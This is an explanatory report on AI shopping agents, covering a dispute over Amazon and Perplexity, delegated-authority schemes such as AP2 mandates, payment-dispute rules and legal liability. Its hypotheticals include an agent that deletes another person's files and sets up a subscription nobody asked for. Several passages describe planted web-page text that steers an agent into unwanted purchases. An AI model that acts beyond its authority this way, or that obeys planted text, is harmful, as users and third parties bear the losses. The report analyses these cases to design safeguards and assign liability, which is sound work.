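The main harm in eBay's case was the load on its servers, which matters less when an agent makes a purchase for one person. An agent that opens a page in the user's browser loads it much as the user would, but it may open more pages. If people look at five coffee machines and their agents look at forty, the shop serves eight times as many pages for the same sale. A limit on requests per customer would deal with this without banning agents.

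Amazon has a better argument on security. The agent has to act as the user inside their account, and Educated Guesswork, a technology blog, stresses how much trust this requires. If hidden text in a review leads an agent to order a hundred phone cases, the user is harmed first, but the shop must handle the returns and the seller may lose money. The panel found Amazon's security concerns unconvincing on the evidence it had. Records of fraudulent or mistaken orders could strengthen Amazon's argument, particularly if they showed that agents cause more of these orders than people do. Even then, the evidence would justify keeping out only unsafe agents, not all agents.

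Advertising is a weaker reason to override the user. A shop may depend on advertising income, and may raise its prices if agents reduce it. But if a site's wish to show advertisements were enough to make a user's software illegal, the same reasoning could apply to many other tools. The ACLU's *Significant Internet Freedom Issues at Stake in Legal Battle* lists ad blockers, price trackers and translation software among the tools that sites might want to forbid, and says that a win for Amazon could also affect screen readers. Perplexity's remark about eyeballs is only partly right, since sellers can influence an agent through a product's position on the page.

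The shop's size also matters. If a small bakery refuses agents, its customers can order by hand or go elsewhere. Amazon's refusal affects far more people, and the company has an interest of its own because it introduced a shopping assistant, Rufus, in 2024. Both are reasons for regulators to look more closely at a large shop's ban, though they don't show that Amazon's security concerns are insincere.

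A user's permission seems enough for an agent to do what the user could do by hand, provided that the agent identifies itself and doesn't take more than the task requires. Perplexity fails the first condition because it refuses to identify the Assistant. Its reluctance is understandable, because the August ruling doesn't oblige Amazon to serve any agent. Amazon can still use technical blocks, and in September it shut Meta's Muse out of its store. An agent that identifies itself may lose access, so providers will be tempted to hide their agents unless shops have a reason to admit honest ones. Shops might be more willing to do so if an agent could prove that a real customer had authorised the order.

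## Proving what the user authorised

A shop that serves agents still needs to know which customer an order comes from and how much that customer allowed the agent to do. The customer needs the same evidence if something goes wrong. Suppose the history of an account at a grocery shop shows a new delivery address, an order for $52 and the start of a weekly subscription, all on the same morning. The customer changed the address by hand, told an agent to place the order, and knew nothing about the subscription. The shop can fairly hold the customer responsible for the address and the order, but someone else may have to explain the subscription. Nobody can tell these actions apart if the history attributes all three to "the customer".

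If the agent has its own credential, the shop can tell which steps it performed. Somebody also has to keep a record of the user's instructions to show whether the user asked for those steps. Even with that record, it can be unclear what the user authorised. The law firm FKKS notes that a user who repeatedly lets an agent do a certain kind of task may have given it implied authority to do so again. For example, a user who has let an agent reorder coffee every month without objecting has arguably authorised next month's order too.

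### What a shared password hides

A website treats whoever enters the right password as the customer, and uses a cookie to keep them logged in. An agent that works in the user's own browser, as Perplexity's Comet does, sends the same cookie. An agent that logs in with the user's password gets its own cookie. In both cases, the site records the agent's actions as the customer's.

Sharing a password with an agent also gives it access to the whole account. A user who only wants the agent to check one price lets it change the delivery address too, and may have to change the password to revoke that access.

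*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical doctor whose agent logs in to a patient portal with ordinary credentials. The portal treats the agent as the doctor and opens every record, including a specialist's video assessment. The agent can process only text, so it recommends a diagnosis without the video, and the doctor overlooks its standard note that it did not use all the information. If the portal had identified the user as a text-only agent, it could have prompted a person to watch the video.

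### Access tokens and their limits

Web services already let users share part of an account. Under OAuth 2.0, a widely used standard, a traveller can let an online calendar read their airline bookings. The traveller logs in with the airline and approves the request, and the airline gives the calendar a token, a string of characters that stands for a limited permission. The permissions a token covers, such as "read bookings", are called its scopes. The calendar never receives the traveller's password, and the airline can cancel the token at any time and distinguish the calendar's requests from the traveller's in its logs.

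This works well for a calendar, because "read bookings" describes nearly everything the calendar will do with the airline. A shop learns much less about what an agent will do from a scope called "place orders", since it covers both breakfast for four and a hundred phone cases. *AI Identity* (2026) argues that developers who apply OAuth to agents unchanged end up with one of two bad arrangements. Either the agent reuses the user's own token, so the service again cannot tell the agent from the user, or it holds a permanent key with very broad powers.

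South and colleagues propose adding two tokens to the one that already identifies a user at login. An agent token describes the agent and, if the developer wishes, its limitations. A delegation token, which the user signs, authorises that agent to act for that user within stated limits and for a stated time. It contains a hash of each of the other two tokens. A hash is a short code computed from a document, and it changes if the document does. A shop could then check that it is dealing with an agent, whom it acts for, and whether that person permitted the action. The signed requests that some providers already send to websites show only which company runs the agent.

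Most people would struggle to write an agent's limits in a form that software can enforce, so South and colleagues propose that a language model translate them from plain language. For example, a user might allow an agent to work in the "projectAlpha" folders but not the financial ones. The model turns this into a list of specific folders, the user corrects and approves the list, and ordinary software enforces it. South and colleagues consider a plain-language limit too unreliable to use alone, because a phrase such as "sensitive data" can mean different things in different contexts.

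The method works better for folders, accounts and spending than for tasks. Software can limit an agent to one shop and $60, but it cannot easily enforce an instruction to buy "a sensible breakfast". The method also relies on users reading the list before they approve it, and studies of approval prompts suggest that many will not.

### One breakfast, step by step

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) applies similar ideas to shopping. Its main record is the mandate, a signed statement of what an agent may buy or pay. In AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, a checkout mandate covers the goods and a payment mandate covers the money. Either can be "open", setting limits for a future purchase, or "closed", covering one finished basket.

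Suppose that a user wants an agent to buy the ingredients for a Japanese breakfast while they are at work. With invented figures, and following AP2's *Flow Examples*, the purchase would go like this:

1. The agent drafts the limits, which are groceries only, from either of two named shops, for at most $60, before Friday evening. A separate screen that runs on ordinary code, with no language model involved, shows them to the user, who approves with a fingerprint. These signed limits are the open mandates. They name the agent's own key, so no other program can use them.
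2. The agent fills a basket at one of the shops for $52.40. The shop signs the basket, which fixes its contents and price.
3. The agent signs closed mandates for that basket with its key. They include the basket's hash, so nobody can swap the fish afterwards without anyone noticing.
4. The user's wallet service checks that $52.40 is within the limit and issues a payment token for this purchase.
5. The shop checks that the basket is the one it signed and meets the user's limits on goods and shops. It then takes payment through its processor, which checks that the token belongs to the basket.
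6. The shop and the processor return signed receipts.

In the unattended purchase, only the agent signs the basket, and its authority comes from the limits the user signed earlier. If the user had stayed, the agent would have shown them the finished basket to sign. The shop or the wallet service can refuse to go ahead until the user returns to approve the basket.

If the user disputes the order, the shop and the agent can produce the checkout mandates and the shop's receipt. The agent, the wallet service, the card network and the processor may each have the payment mandates and the processor's receipt. AP2 does not list the user as a source for these records. The user would have to get copies from the agent's provider, which may be the company they are complaining about.

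| What went wrong | What the signed records show | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| The order came to $75 | A basket above the signed limit | Why the wallet service let it through |
| The user signed a basket with the wrong fish | The user's agreement to that fish | Whether the user noticed |
| The agent misread the request and bought the wrong fish | A basket within the limits, signed by the agent | Whether the request covered that fish |
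| Text on a web page steered the agent to overpriced fish | A basket within the limits, signed by the agent | That anyone had steered it |
| The parcel never arrived | A valid purchase and payment | Whether the shop sent it |

An earlier version of AP2 discussed several such cases, including an agent that picks blue shoes instead of red ones. It offered them only as a guide, "not a binding contract", because each payment network sets its own liability rules.

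### What a signature leaves open

A signature shows that whoever controls a key agreed to a document, but not that they read or understood it. AP2 also allows the agent's provider to sign with its own key instead of the user's. A mandate signed this way is only the provider's claim that the user agreed, which is weak evidence in a dispute between the two.

PayPal says that mandates give consumers "non-repudiable proof of intent", meaning proof that the signer cannot credibly deny. This proof helps a user whose agent went over the limit, as with the $75 order. But in most other disputes, the shop or the bank will want to hold the user to their signature.

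The agent may also write the text that the user signs. AP2's earlier version had the agent restate the request in its own words for the user to approve. Users may well notice a mistake in the restatement, but they are less likely to notice an omission.

Vague requests cause trouble even when everyone behaves well. Mondaq's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* describes an agent that books a connecting flight exactly as its user specified, but with only an hour to clear customs and recheck the bags. The user never said the connection had to be possible, because a human travel agent would have known. According to ABC Money's *Amex sets out how AI shopping agents should prove what customers asked for* (2026), American Express plans to protect cardholders against agents' mistakes, but warns that claims may fail if the request used subjective words such as "best" or "really nice". People are likely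 to use such words when they want the agent to choose for them.

In AP2's example, a user authorises an agent to buy two concert tickets for up to $1,000, as close to the stage as possible. The seller finds three kinds of seat that fit, and may either ask the user to choose or sell them the cheapest. The seller therefore helps decide whether to consult the user. Under AP2, sellers are expected to weigh the sales lost by asking against the returns and complaints avoided. A user who cares which seats they get would do better to have the agent ask them before buying.

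### When someone else steers the agent

Signed limits reduce the damage when text planted on a web page redirects an agent. South and colleagues point out that even a manipulated model cannot exceed permissions that ordinary software enforces. The breakfast agent could waste at most $60, provided it could not spend the same limit twice. AP2 forbids an agent from reusing its limits unless the earlier attempt was rejected.

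If a purchase that a stranger chose is within the limits, it passes all the checks, and the records document the user's authority for it. *Whispers of Wealth* (2026) makes the general point that AP2 enforces correct signatures but does not guarantee that the information behind a basket was trustworthy.

Whether the user authorised that purchase depends partly on who is asking. Suppose someone gives a neighbour $60 to buy fish at the market, and a false sign by the entrance sends the neighbour to the wrong stall. If the fishmonger there is honest and had no way of knowing about the sign, he can reasonably say that the neighbour had authority to buy. If he put up the sign himself, he cannot fairly treat the money as the buyer's consent. Likewise, a mandate is good evidence for a shop that dealt honestly with a misdirected agent, but very poor evidence for whoever planted the text that misdirected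 it. Signing the mandate's limits does not put the user at fault for the trick in either case, though the law may still have to decide who bears the loss.

To make this argument, the user has to know that someone interfered. Wagner and Mushahwar note in *Who Said 'Buy'?* that a legitimate agent that misread its instructions, a compromised agent and an impostor could lead to very different outcomes but may be hard to tell apart early in a dispute. A mandate can expose an impostor that lacks the agent's key. Distinguishing an agent that misread its instructions from one redirected by planted text requires a log of what the agent read before it chose, including a copy of the page, because whoever planted the text may have since removed it.

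Proving what the user authorised becomes harder when one agent passes work to another. AP2's current version does not cover such delegation. *AI Identity* finds no widely deployed token format that lets every service along the chain trace an action back to the person who started it.

### Pilots and dispute rules in late 2026

Most of these schemes are still in trials. In March 2026, Mastercard and Santander completed what they described as Europe's first live payment by an AI agent within a regulated banking framework, as The Paypers' *Chargebacks911 flags dispute risk gap in agentic commerce* reports. Visa runs a programme in which banks test agents' payments with live cards and real merchants. The FIDO Alliance (2026), which develops industry standards for passwordless sign-in, announced in April that it would build a common standard from AP2 and a related Mastercard design, Verifiable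 Intent. It also set up a group to work on distinguishing users' actions from their agents' actions. American Express published its own scheme on October 13. Agents would need the cardholder's authenticated instructions before they could get a payment credential, but ABC Money reports that no live service uses the scheme yet.

Card networks have made more progress on which records to keep than on who bears the loss. *Visa's Agentic Payment Rules Expose Compliance Tensions* (Witherspoon, Carroll and Perfetti, 2026) dates Visa's framework to April 18. According to Mondaq, Visa requires companies that offer payments by agents to register, authenticate the user's instruction, enforce controls that match it and keep transaction records. TinyFish's *When the First Agent Purchase Gets Disputed*, a company newsletter, adds that order confirmations must be kept for 120 days. A confirmation would show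 which flight the agent booked but not how the agent interpreted the request.

American Express has promised future protection but has not yet published the full terms. The protection would apply only if the cardholder had authorised a registered agent, the agent had sent American Express the authenticated instructions, and the cardholder had first tried to return the goods where possible.

Disputes about agents' purchases go through rules written for human shoppers. Mekkaoui explains in *Chargebacks* that under one Visa rule a merchant can defeat a claim of fraud by producing earlier undisputed purchases that share details with the disputed one, such as the device or internet address. This evidence is a poor guide to whether the user authorised an agent's order. An order from an agent in the user's own browser would match the earlier purchases even if the user never wanted it, while an order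 from an agent on its provider's servers might not match even if the user did. Visa handled 106 million disputes in 2025 (Maruccia, 2026, *Visa processed 106 million disputes last year*), so nobody is likely to study a long conversation with an agent for every disputed purchase.

PYMNTS's *Card Networks Use B2B Payments to Write the Rules for Agentic Commerce* treats who pays for an authorised agent's mistake as an open question. Mondaq's *When The AI Purchase Goes Wrong, Who Pays* predicts that many of these disputes will depend on who can prove their account of events. That would favour shops and providers, which routinely keep records, over users, who mostly do not.

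### The case against logging everything

Chargebacks911, a company that handles payment disputes, recommends logging an agent's behaviour throughout a purchase, not only at checkout. It sells a system for this, but the advice makes sense because an order confirmation cannot show planted text. But a log detailed enough to show that text also contains a lot about the user. The breakfast log might show what the household eats, how many people live there and when they are out. If the agent also reads email, the log will include messages from people who never agreed to the logging. Wagner and Mushahwar ask who owns such records and whether the user's permission covered everything the agent collected.

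If every shop checks an agent's credentials with the same identity provider, that company may learn every shop the agent visits. South and colleagues discuss an alternative in which the agent carries signed credentials and reveals only the facts a particular shop needs. They note that the central system has better-tested support for tasks such as cancelling a permission, and they expect a mixture of the two approaches to be the most practical.

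AP2 already requires agents to show each party only the limits it has to check, so a shop need not learn that the user would have paid $60. This protects the user's money as well as their privacy. In an example from AP2's earlier version, a shopper tells an agent that they would pay up to 20 percent more for a jacket in green. The seller's agent reads this in the mandate, finds a green one and offers it at a higher price. The shopper may be glad to get the jacket, but the seller also learned how much extra they were willing to pay.

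As a compromise, the user could control the full log while an independent party held only its hash. In a dispute, the user could release the relevant log, and the hash would prove that nobody had altered it. Once the period for disputes had passed, the user could delete the log. If the agent runs on its provider's servers, the provider can see the pages anyway, so the user's privacy would depend on how soon the provider deletes its own copy. Users could also withhold a log that counted against them, so a card network might have to count a missing log in the shop's favour.

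## Who is bound and who pays under the law

Signed limits and logs can show what an agent did and what its user allowed, but courts still have to decide whether the user owes the shop for an order and who compensates a person the agent has harmed. American lawmakers mostly answered the first question in 1999, before agents did much shopping. The law on harm is less settled and depends largely on who was careless.

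### Orders that no person reviewed

In the United States, the basic rules come from the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (UETA), a 1999 model statute from the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws for state legislatures to enact. Every state except New York has adopted it, according to *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*, an article by the law firm Proskauer. Under section 14, two programs can form a contract for the people using them "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" what the programs did. The Massachusetts statute *Automated transactions; contracts* repeats this rule word for word.

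UETA calls such a program an "electronic agent", but its official comments describe it as a tool whose user is generally responsible for the results. A user therefore can't escape a purchase just by showing that they never intended that particular one. In the drafters' view, the necessary intention comes from programming and using the machine. In one of their examples, a computer orders goods when stock runs low, and the order is the owner's act, as it would be if an authorised employee had typed it.

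The federal E-SIGN Act followed in 2000 and also applies in New York. Under it, a court cannot reject a contract merely because a program helped to form it, as long as the program's action is legally attributable to the person to be bound.

That condition is harder to apply now. UETA's comments attribute an order to the person "operating or programing the machine", which in 1999 would often have been one company. Today the user types the request, and the provider programs and runs the agent. The user is the more natural buyer, since the provider does not want to own the fish, but the comments do not settle this. The drafters also assumed that a program could act only within its preset programming, though they foresaw programs that learn from experience and left courts to adapt the definition if such programs appeared.

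### When a buyer can undo a mistake

Section 10 of UETA protects people who make mistakes while dealing with someone else's program. Suppose a customer types 1,000 instead of 100 on a shop's website, and the site offers no chance to catch or correct the error. The customer can cancel if they tell the shop promptly, follow its reasonable instructions for returning or destroying the goods, and have not used or benefited from them. A shop can avoid such cancellations by adding a confirmation screen, but cannot remove the right through its terms.

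The right covers only errors that a person makes. If the user asks for 100 and their own agent orders 1,000, the ordinary law of mistake applies. A buyer who alone was mistaken generally has to show that the seller had reason to know of the mistake, or that enforcing the deal would be unconscionable. The buyer must also not have taken on the risk of the mistake. A household's order for 1,000 jars of jam might alert a shop to the mistake, but an order for the wrong jam would not.

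People who delegate their shopping lose a protection they would have if they clicked the buttons themselves. This is partly reasonable, because a shop can redesign its own website but not its customers' agents. The drafters wanted shops to build a confirmation screen as a safeguard, but it is of little use if the agent that made the mistake also clicks "confirm".

### What the UN model law adds

The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) adopted its Model Law on Automated Contracting in July 2024. It has no force until a country enacts it. In the official guide, UNCITRAL (2025) explains that it wrote its earlier texts assuming that the parties to a contract programmed or operated their own systems. The new law also takes account of systems that other companies run and that the parties can barely control.

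Under article 7, the parties may agree on a procedure for attributing an automated action to a person. Otherwise, the action is attributed to the person who uses the system for that purpose, even if the outcome was unexpected. A court can consider who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited. In the breakfast order, the user deployed the agent and gets the food, while the provider controls most of the settings. UNCITRAL also separates attribution from liability, so a user who owes the shop for an order may still have a claim against the provider.

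Article 8, which countries may leave out, protects users from some unexpected actions by their agents. A seller cannot rely on an order if the user could not reasonably have expected it and the seller knew, or should have known, that the user did not expect it. Unlike UETA's right to cancel, this covers the agent's own errors and interference by outsiders. A seller who hid text on a page to trigger an order would probably lose the sale, because the seller knew why the agent had placed it.

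An honest shop usually doesn't know what its customer expected, so article 8 would rarely help a customer who gets the wrong jam. The parties can also agree to exclude it, which a shop might do in its standard terms. The article is optional because some participants in the drafting thought that existing law was adequate and that a special rule might interfere with it.

### Why the law of agency does not apply directly

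The legal scholar DeMott explains in *Agency Law in Cyberspace* why the law on people who act for others does not apply to a user's software agent, even though the agent resembles an employee or a broker. A legal agent must be a person who consents to act for someone else, under their control. A program cannot consent, hold rights or owe duties, so she compares it to a typewriter or a fax machine. The Ninth Circuit took a similar view when it called Perplexity's Assistant a tool.

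Users of software agents lack one way to avoid liability that employers have. Employers are liable for wrongs that employees commit within the scope of their employment, a rule quoted in Open Casebook's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts*. An employer may avoid liability if the employee was on a "frolic", pursuing some purpose of their own. DeMott argues that a malfunctioning program is never on a frolic, even if neither its designer nor its user anticipated what it did.

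However, the law of agency has better developed rules on how far one person can act for another. In a 1917 case that DeMott describes, Thomas Edison's company told its representative to promise singers payment only if their recitals brought in revenue. He hired them on the usual unconditional terms, which the company had to honour because the singers could not have guessed the restriction. In a 2006 case, a man with a company email address bought scrap railcars, and his cheque for $115,757.36 bounced. The seller could not collect from the company, because an email address alone did not show that he had authority to buy railcars for it.

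By analogy, if a user privately tells an agent to avoid subscriptions and it buys one anyway, an honest shop that had no way to know about the instruction should still be able to hold the user to the purchase. But a car dealer should not assume that an agent may buy a car because it has access to a grocery account.

Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, also reject applying the law of agency directly. Human representatives behave well partly because they can be dismissed or sued, but neither threat deters software. Desai and Riedl instead treat the law as a list of goals for developers to meet and harms for them to avoid.

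One concept they would borrow is implied authority. In their example, a manager tells an assistant at 3 p.m. to get an urgent document to an office 250 miles away by 9 a.m. the next day. The assistant pays $150 for FedEx, although UPS costs $100 and the postal service $75. The manager named no carrier, but the assistant could reasonably believe that the instruction covered FedEx. A developer could similarly ask whether a careful human assistant told to "buy the ingredients" would think this covered a weekly delivery. The assistant probably would not, which suggests that a software agent should ask before setting one up.

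Desai and Riedl find that computer scientists have given much less thought to loyalty, the duty to put the client's interests ahead of one's own. They want developers to include it when they train models to follow human values. They rely partly on APIs, the interfaces programs use to make requests of each other, to enforce limits on an agent's authority, because a shop can build its API to refuse an improper order. This restrains an agent more firmly than the threat of a lawsuit, but it is less effective when the agent clicks through a shop's pages as a person would.

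Some scholars want the law to recognise advanced programs as legal agents, which would bring in established rules that protect users and third parties. But some of those rules assume that a disloyal or careless agent can pay. If a program has no money, the injured person still needs a claim against the user or the provider, and recognising the program as an agent would not by itself settle which of them is liable.

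### "My agent did it"

The law on harm also starts by excluding the machine as a responsible party. Wobbrock (1998), in *The Law and Policy of Autonomous Software Agents*, noted that before agents, lawyers deciding who was responsible for a dangerous product considered the manufacturer, the seller and the purchaser, but not the product. He wondered what would happen when an agent bought fraudulent theatre tickets or deleted an important email. Heckman and Wobbrock (1999), in *Liability for Autonomous Agent Design*, answered that a user would be tempted to say "but my agent did it", and that courts had rejected such defences. They argued that a person causes every malfunction, because computers only follow instructions.

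This rules out blaming the software but doesn't settle which person is responsible. Because an agent can surprise its user, Heckman and Wobbrock expected users to blame the designer and courts to look harder for faults in the design.

A designer is negligent if they fail to take reasonable care and this causes harm of a kind they could have foreseen. One common test of reasonable care compares the burden of a precaution with the probability of an injury multiplied by its severity. Horvitz's agent makes nearly the same comparison to decide whether to ask the user before acting, but a court also counts losses to third parties.

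Foreseeability is the difficult part, as it is in Matthias's argument for a responsibility gap. Heckman and Wobbrock thought that an agent's adaptation to its user might excuse the designer from a charge of negligence. That seems too generous because, as they point out, a designer must foresee the nature of an injury but not its extent. If an agent can delete files, wrongly deleted files are a foreseeable injury.

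They advised designers to let agents make only decisions that facts alone can settle, such as cutting the power above 120 km/h, and not judgments such as whether a fabric "will look attractive". People now use agents largely for such judgments, so few developers will follow this advice. Other parts of their advice remain more useful. They wanted agents to act and adapt slowly enough for people to supervise them, even if the agents performed worse as a result. They also wanted users to understand what an agent can do and how it decides, and warned that courts would probably hold the designer responsible if users didn't.

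### Dividing the fault

A careless user may lose some or all of their compensation. In Heckman and Wobbrock's example, a test version of an agent contains negligent code and comes with a booklet warning against installing it on a certain make of computer. The user ignores the booklet and loses the contents of a hard drive. If a court puts 90 percent of the fault on the user and the loss is $1,000, the result depends on the state:

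| Rule | What the user recovers |
|---|---|
| Pure comparative fault | $100 |
| Partial comparative fault with a 50 percent threshold | Nothing |
| Contributory negligence (very few states) | Nothing |

If the user had read the warning, understood it and gone ahead, most states would not hold the designer liable at all, because the user had assumed the risk. A provider may hope that approval prompts will protect it in the same way, but a click on an unread or uninformative prompt does not show that the user understood the danger.

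Strict product liability, which makes a seller pay for harm from a defective product even when the seller is not at fault, gave software users little protection in 1999. Heckman and Wobbrock explain that it covered tangible products but not services, and that most states excluded purely financial losses. They thought an agent sold on the mass market would probably count as a product. An agent that its provider runs as a service fits that category less well.

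### Cases and statutes since 2024

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal rejected something close to the "my agent did it" defence. In November 2022, after his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked a chatbot on Air Canada's website about fares. The chatbot wrongly suggested that he could apply for a bereavement discount after booking. Air Canada in effect treated the chatbot as a separate legal entity, but the tribunal found that it was part of the airline's website. Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate and owed Moffatt $650.88 in damages, according to Mondaq's *Airline Ordered to Compensate a BC Man*. The tribunal handles small claims and its decisions bind no other court, but its reasoning would fit any business that uses software to communicate with customers.

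In *Mobley v. Workday*, a job applicant, Derek Mobley, alleged that Workday's screening software discriminated against him by race, age and disability. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin, of the federal court in northern California, allowed the case to proceed on the theory that Workday was the legal agent of the employers who used its software, because they had delegated the rejection of candidates to Workday. DeMott's objection does not arise here because the legal agent in this theory is the company, not its program. The ruling did not decide whether Workday had discriminated, and it interpreted employment statutes that expressly cover employers' legal agents. If courts extended the theory to personal software agents, a provider might owe its users loyalty and care.

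From January 1, 2026, a California statute bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. They may still challenge causation or foreseeability and argue that others were at fault, so users and companies can dispute which of them is responsible.

The European Union has gone further with its new Product Liability Directive, which covers products put on the market after December 9, 2026, and counts software as a product, including software that runs on a provider's servers. An injured person must show a defect, damage and a causal link, but doesn't have to show carelessness. Courts judging whether a product is defective consider its ability to keep learning after release, so a developer can't simply blame bad luck when a product changes. If a manufacturer fails to disclose evidence that a court has ordered, the court presumes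 a defect. The directive covers injury, damage to property and the loss of private data, but not purely financial losses.

Providers' terms of service, however, tend to make users responsible for how they use the product and to limit what the provider will pay. In 2025, for example, OpenAI's US terms capped its liability at the greater of $100 or what the user had paid over the previous year. Nissenbaum criticised this arrangement as ownership without liability.

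### One errand under each rule

Suppose a member of a local history society asks an agent to buy a spare hard drive and free some space in the society's shared online folder. The agent orders a $120 drive with the wrong connector, then permanently deletes another member's scans of his family photographs. That member, whom the user has never met, pays $800 to restore them.

| Rule | The $120 drive | The $800 scans |
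|---|---|---|
| UETA and E-SIGN | The user owes the shop | Not covered |
| UNCITRAL, with article 8 | The user owes the shop unless it should have known of the error | Not covered |
| American negligence law | Usually no claim for a purely financial loss | The user, the provider or both pay, according to fault |
| American strict product liability | No claim in most states | Doubtful, since the agent may be a service |
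| California's 2026 statute | Does not cancel the order | Neither defendant can blame the agent |
| EU directive | No claim | The provider pays if the agent was defective |
| Provider's terms | Limit the user's claim against the provider | Do not bind the owner of the scans |

The user will probably have to rely on the shop's returns policy for the drive. In the EU, consumers can usually return an online purchase within 14 days without giving a reason. If the shop's own chatbot had said that the drive would fit, she could also cite *Moffatt*, although in that case a person, not a software agent, relied on the chatbot. She could use *Mobley* only by analogy, to argue that the provider acted as her legal agent and should have taken more care.

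In the case of the deleted scans, a court would ask what care each defendant took. The user knew that other people kept files in the folder but set no limits on the agent. The provider let the agent delete files permanently when it could have moved them to a trash folder for 30 days. If the agent deletes the wrong shared files once in 1,000 cleanups and each mistake causes an $800 loss, the expected loss is 80 cents per cleanup. A confirmation prompt would prevent only about 11 cents of that loss if users caught mistakes as rarely as Anthropic's testers did, while a trash folder would prevent most of it at almost no cost. A provider that offered only the prompt would therefore have a weak defence.

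If the court assigned a quarter of the fault to the user and the rest to the provider, the user would owe $200 and the provider $600. In some states the owner could collect the whole $800 from either one and leave the two to divide it between themselves. Under the EU directive, his claim against the provider would depend on whether people are entitled to expect an agent not to destroy other members' files. The directive would give him no claim if he used the scans in his business.

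### Who should bear the loss

Making users pay is simple. The user chose to act through an agent and gets the benefit, and a shop or a stranger can usually find the user more easily than a distant provider. If users could keep their agents' good bargains and disown the bad ones, nobody would deal with those agents, a point Desai and Riedl make about human representatives. But users can do little about how an agent selects files to delete, so making them pay for everything would not make the agent much safer.

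Providers are better placed than users to prevent errors, and they can insure against the rest or spread the cost across all their customers. This is the usual argument for strict product liability. But under strict liability, careful users would subsidise reckless ones, and providers might protect themselves by restricting what agents can do or by asking for approval so often that the agent is hardly worth using.

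Placing the loss on whoever controlled the harmful step is, in principle, the fairest of the three options. The provider would be liable for permanent deletion, the user for sending the agent into a shared folder, and a shop for a subscription box it ticked in advance. But proving who controlled what could easily cost more than $800, and the provider holds most of the evidence. Presuming a defect when a provider withholds its records, as the EU directive does, reduces this problem.

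The three approaches can work together if the outsider's claim comes first. An honest shop could hold the user to the order, and the owner of the scans could recover from either defendant. The user and the provider would then divide the loss according to how much control each had. This works only if the provider can't use its terms to shift its share back to the user. Even then, hardly anyone will sue over a $120 hard drive, so a promise to refund agents' mistakes, like the one American Express has announced, would help most users more than a right to sue.
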